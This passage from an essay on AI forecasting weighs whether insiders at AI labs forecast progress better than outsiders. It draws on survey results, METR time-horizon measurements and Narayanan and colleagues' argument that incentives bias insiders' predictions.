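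The panel had better public information in spring 2026. From 20 April to 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the longest software task, on METR's measure, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Almost all the progress that the experts had expected by December had happened before the survey closed.

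Anthropic's staff, who had been using the model for weeks, would probably have given a higher forecast. But Anthropic had published its test results almost two weeks before the survey began, so most of what the panel needed was public. The panel lacked METR's measurement, but Anthropic's staff may not have had it either.

In that survey, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Since 2025, they had also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. The superforecasters had been more cautious than the experts in 2025 but were now more optimistic on this question. Because this changed so much within a year, it is hard to attribute the gaps between groups to stable differences in what their members know.

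### A former insider in the 2025 survey

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until 2024, then led the AI Futures Project and its scenario AI 2027. In AI Digest's 2025 survey, he ranked 8th of the 138 people who answered before OpenAI announced o3.

Kokotajlo's rank fits the idea that working at a lab helps, but it is one person's result, and a random respondent would do as well about 6% of the time. His private information was also at least half a year old by the time of the survey. Ajeya Cotra, another early respondent, finished third overall without having worked at OpenAI. Two of Kokotajlo's colleagues who answered after the announcement, Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen, came 10th and 16th.

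The forecasters' mistakes are more informative than their ranks. The AI Futures Project reports that its staff did especially well on Cybench, the hacking benchmark, where most respondents' forecasts were too low. Relative to other forecasters, Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, because they expected faster progress on AI research tasks than occurred. Vollmer also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters who expected fast progress in general would show this pattern of hits and misses without any secret information.

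### Whether to defer to insiders

One argument for deferring to insiders is that they see the next model first. OpenAI's staff knew about GPT-4 seven months before its release and had convincing evidence for o1's method about ten months before o1's. An outsider who trusted a well-informed employee during those months would have forecast better. Insiders also learn about failures that companies seldom publish, such as the limits of reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks.

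In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, published in December 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued that people should stop deferring to industry insiders. Their immediate reason was that the industry had suddenly changed its story. For years its leaders had assured the public that larger training runs would keep producing better models. Then news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models, and within weeks many insiders were saying that progress would come from computation at answer time instead.

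The three researchers accept that insiders know things outsiders don't, but they put the advantage at a few months at most, because several companies are close to the frontier and some publish their models. That is close to Shlegeris's estimate of 2.5 months for a well-connected researcher. They call an advantage of that size minor for a three-year forecast. A three-month head start cuts the error of a three-year forecast by only about 4% to 8%, depending on how quickly errors grow with time.

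They also doubt that insiders' technical skill adds much. Universities have as much expertise, and most AI forecasts are crude extrapolations of a trend. Once a model works, what happens next depends on business and society, where engineers have no special knowledge and tend to be overconfident. Industry leaders were too optimistic about self-driving cars for most of a decade. The guesses about ChatGPT's users fit this argument too, though OpenAI's staff guessed too low.

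Narayanan and colleagues mainly object that incentives can bias insiders' forecasts. Ilya Sutskever promoted larger training runs at OpenAI when the company needed to raise money for them. By late 2024 he was running a start-up with much less capital, and was saying that the age of scaling had given way to one of "wonder and discovery". Narayanan and colleagues suggest that he may have been telling investors what his new company needed them to believe. They add that people in the industry come to believe their own hype. People who expect AI to transform the world soon also have more reason to join a lab, so some insiders may have been optimistic before they saw any private information.

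Incentives can cancel an insider's information advantage even when the bias they cause is smaller than the insider's remaining error. Suppose an outsider's forecast for a benchmark a year ahead typically misses by 10 points, and inside information would reduce that to 8. If incentives also make the insider's forecast 6 points too high on average, its typical miss is √(8² + 6²) = 10 points, the same as the outsider's. But a listener who knows the size of the bias can subtract it, which makes the insider's forecast the better one.

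The argument from insiders' changes of mind is weaker. Forecasters should change their minds when a large training run disappoints, and an insider who never did so would deserve less trust. The essay offers incentives only as a possible explanation for Sutskever's change of mind, and they would have explained it equally well if he had kept praising scale to raise more money. If selection or hype had a strong effect, industry staff should be more optimistic than other experts, but the LEAP results, from a paper that Narayanan co-wrote, give no sign of this.

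The essay appeared before OpenAI announced o3, so it tested how well outsiders could forecast with public information. Narayanan and colleagues expected computation at answer time to bring rapid short-term progress, mainly in areas with checkable answers such as mathematics and coding. They had found that reasoning models did poorly as agents. On their benchmark, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of research papers, the best agent scored 38% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% with the smaller o1-mini. They thought this weakness was fairly easy to fix and that fixing it could bring significant new abilities, such as building complex apps from a prompt. Claude Code appeared two months after the essay.

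They were less sure how far the gains would go. OpenAI's chart of o1's scores didn't show whether performance was about to level off, and they judged the evidence for continued gains unconvincing. OpenAI's staff knew the gains had continued because they already had o3. For the few weeks or months before OpenAI announced o3, an insider's opinion on this question was more informative than a careful reading of everything published.

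Narayanan and colleagues proposed collecting and checking every prediction that prominent insiders had made about AI over ten years, to show how far to discount each person and whether chief executives are worse than researchers. Without such a record, listeners can still distinguish between kinds of statement. A writer at Redwood Research trusted the precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, because more people check those before publication, but put little trust in Amodei's casual remarks, even on a question as simple as who writes the company's code. In autumn 2025 Amodei called a higher figure for AI's share of that code "absolutely true" when the real share was about half. The later figure of over 90%, by contrast, appeared in a document that investors would rely on.
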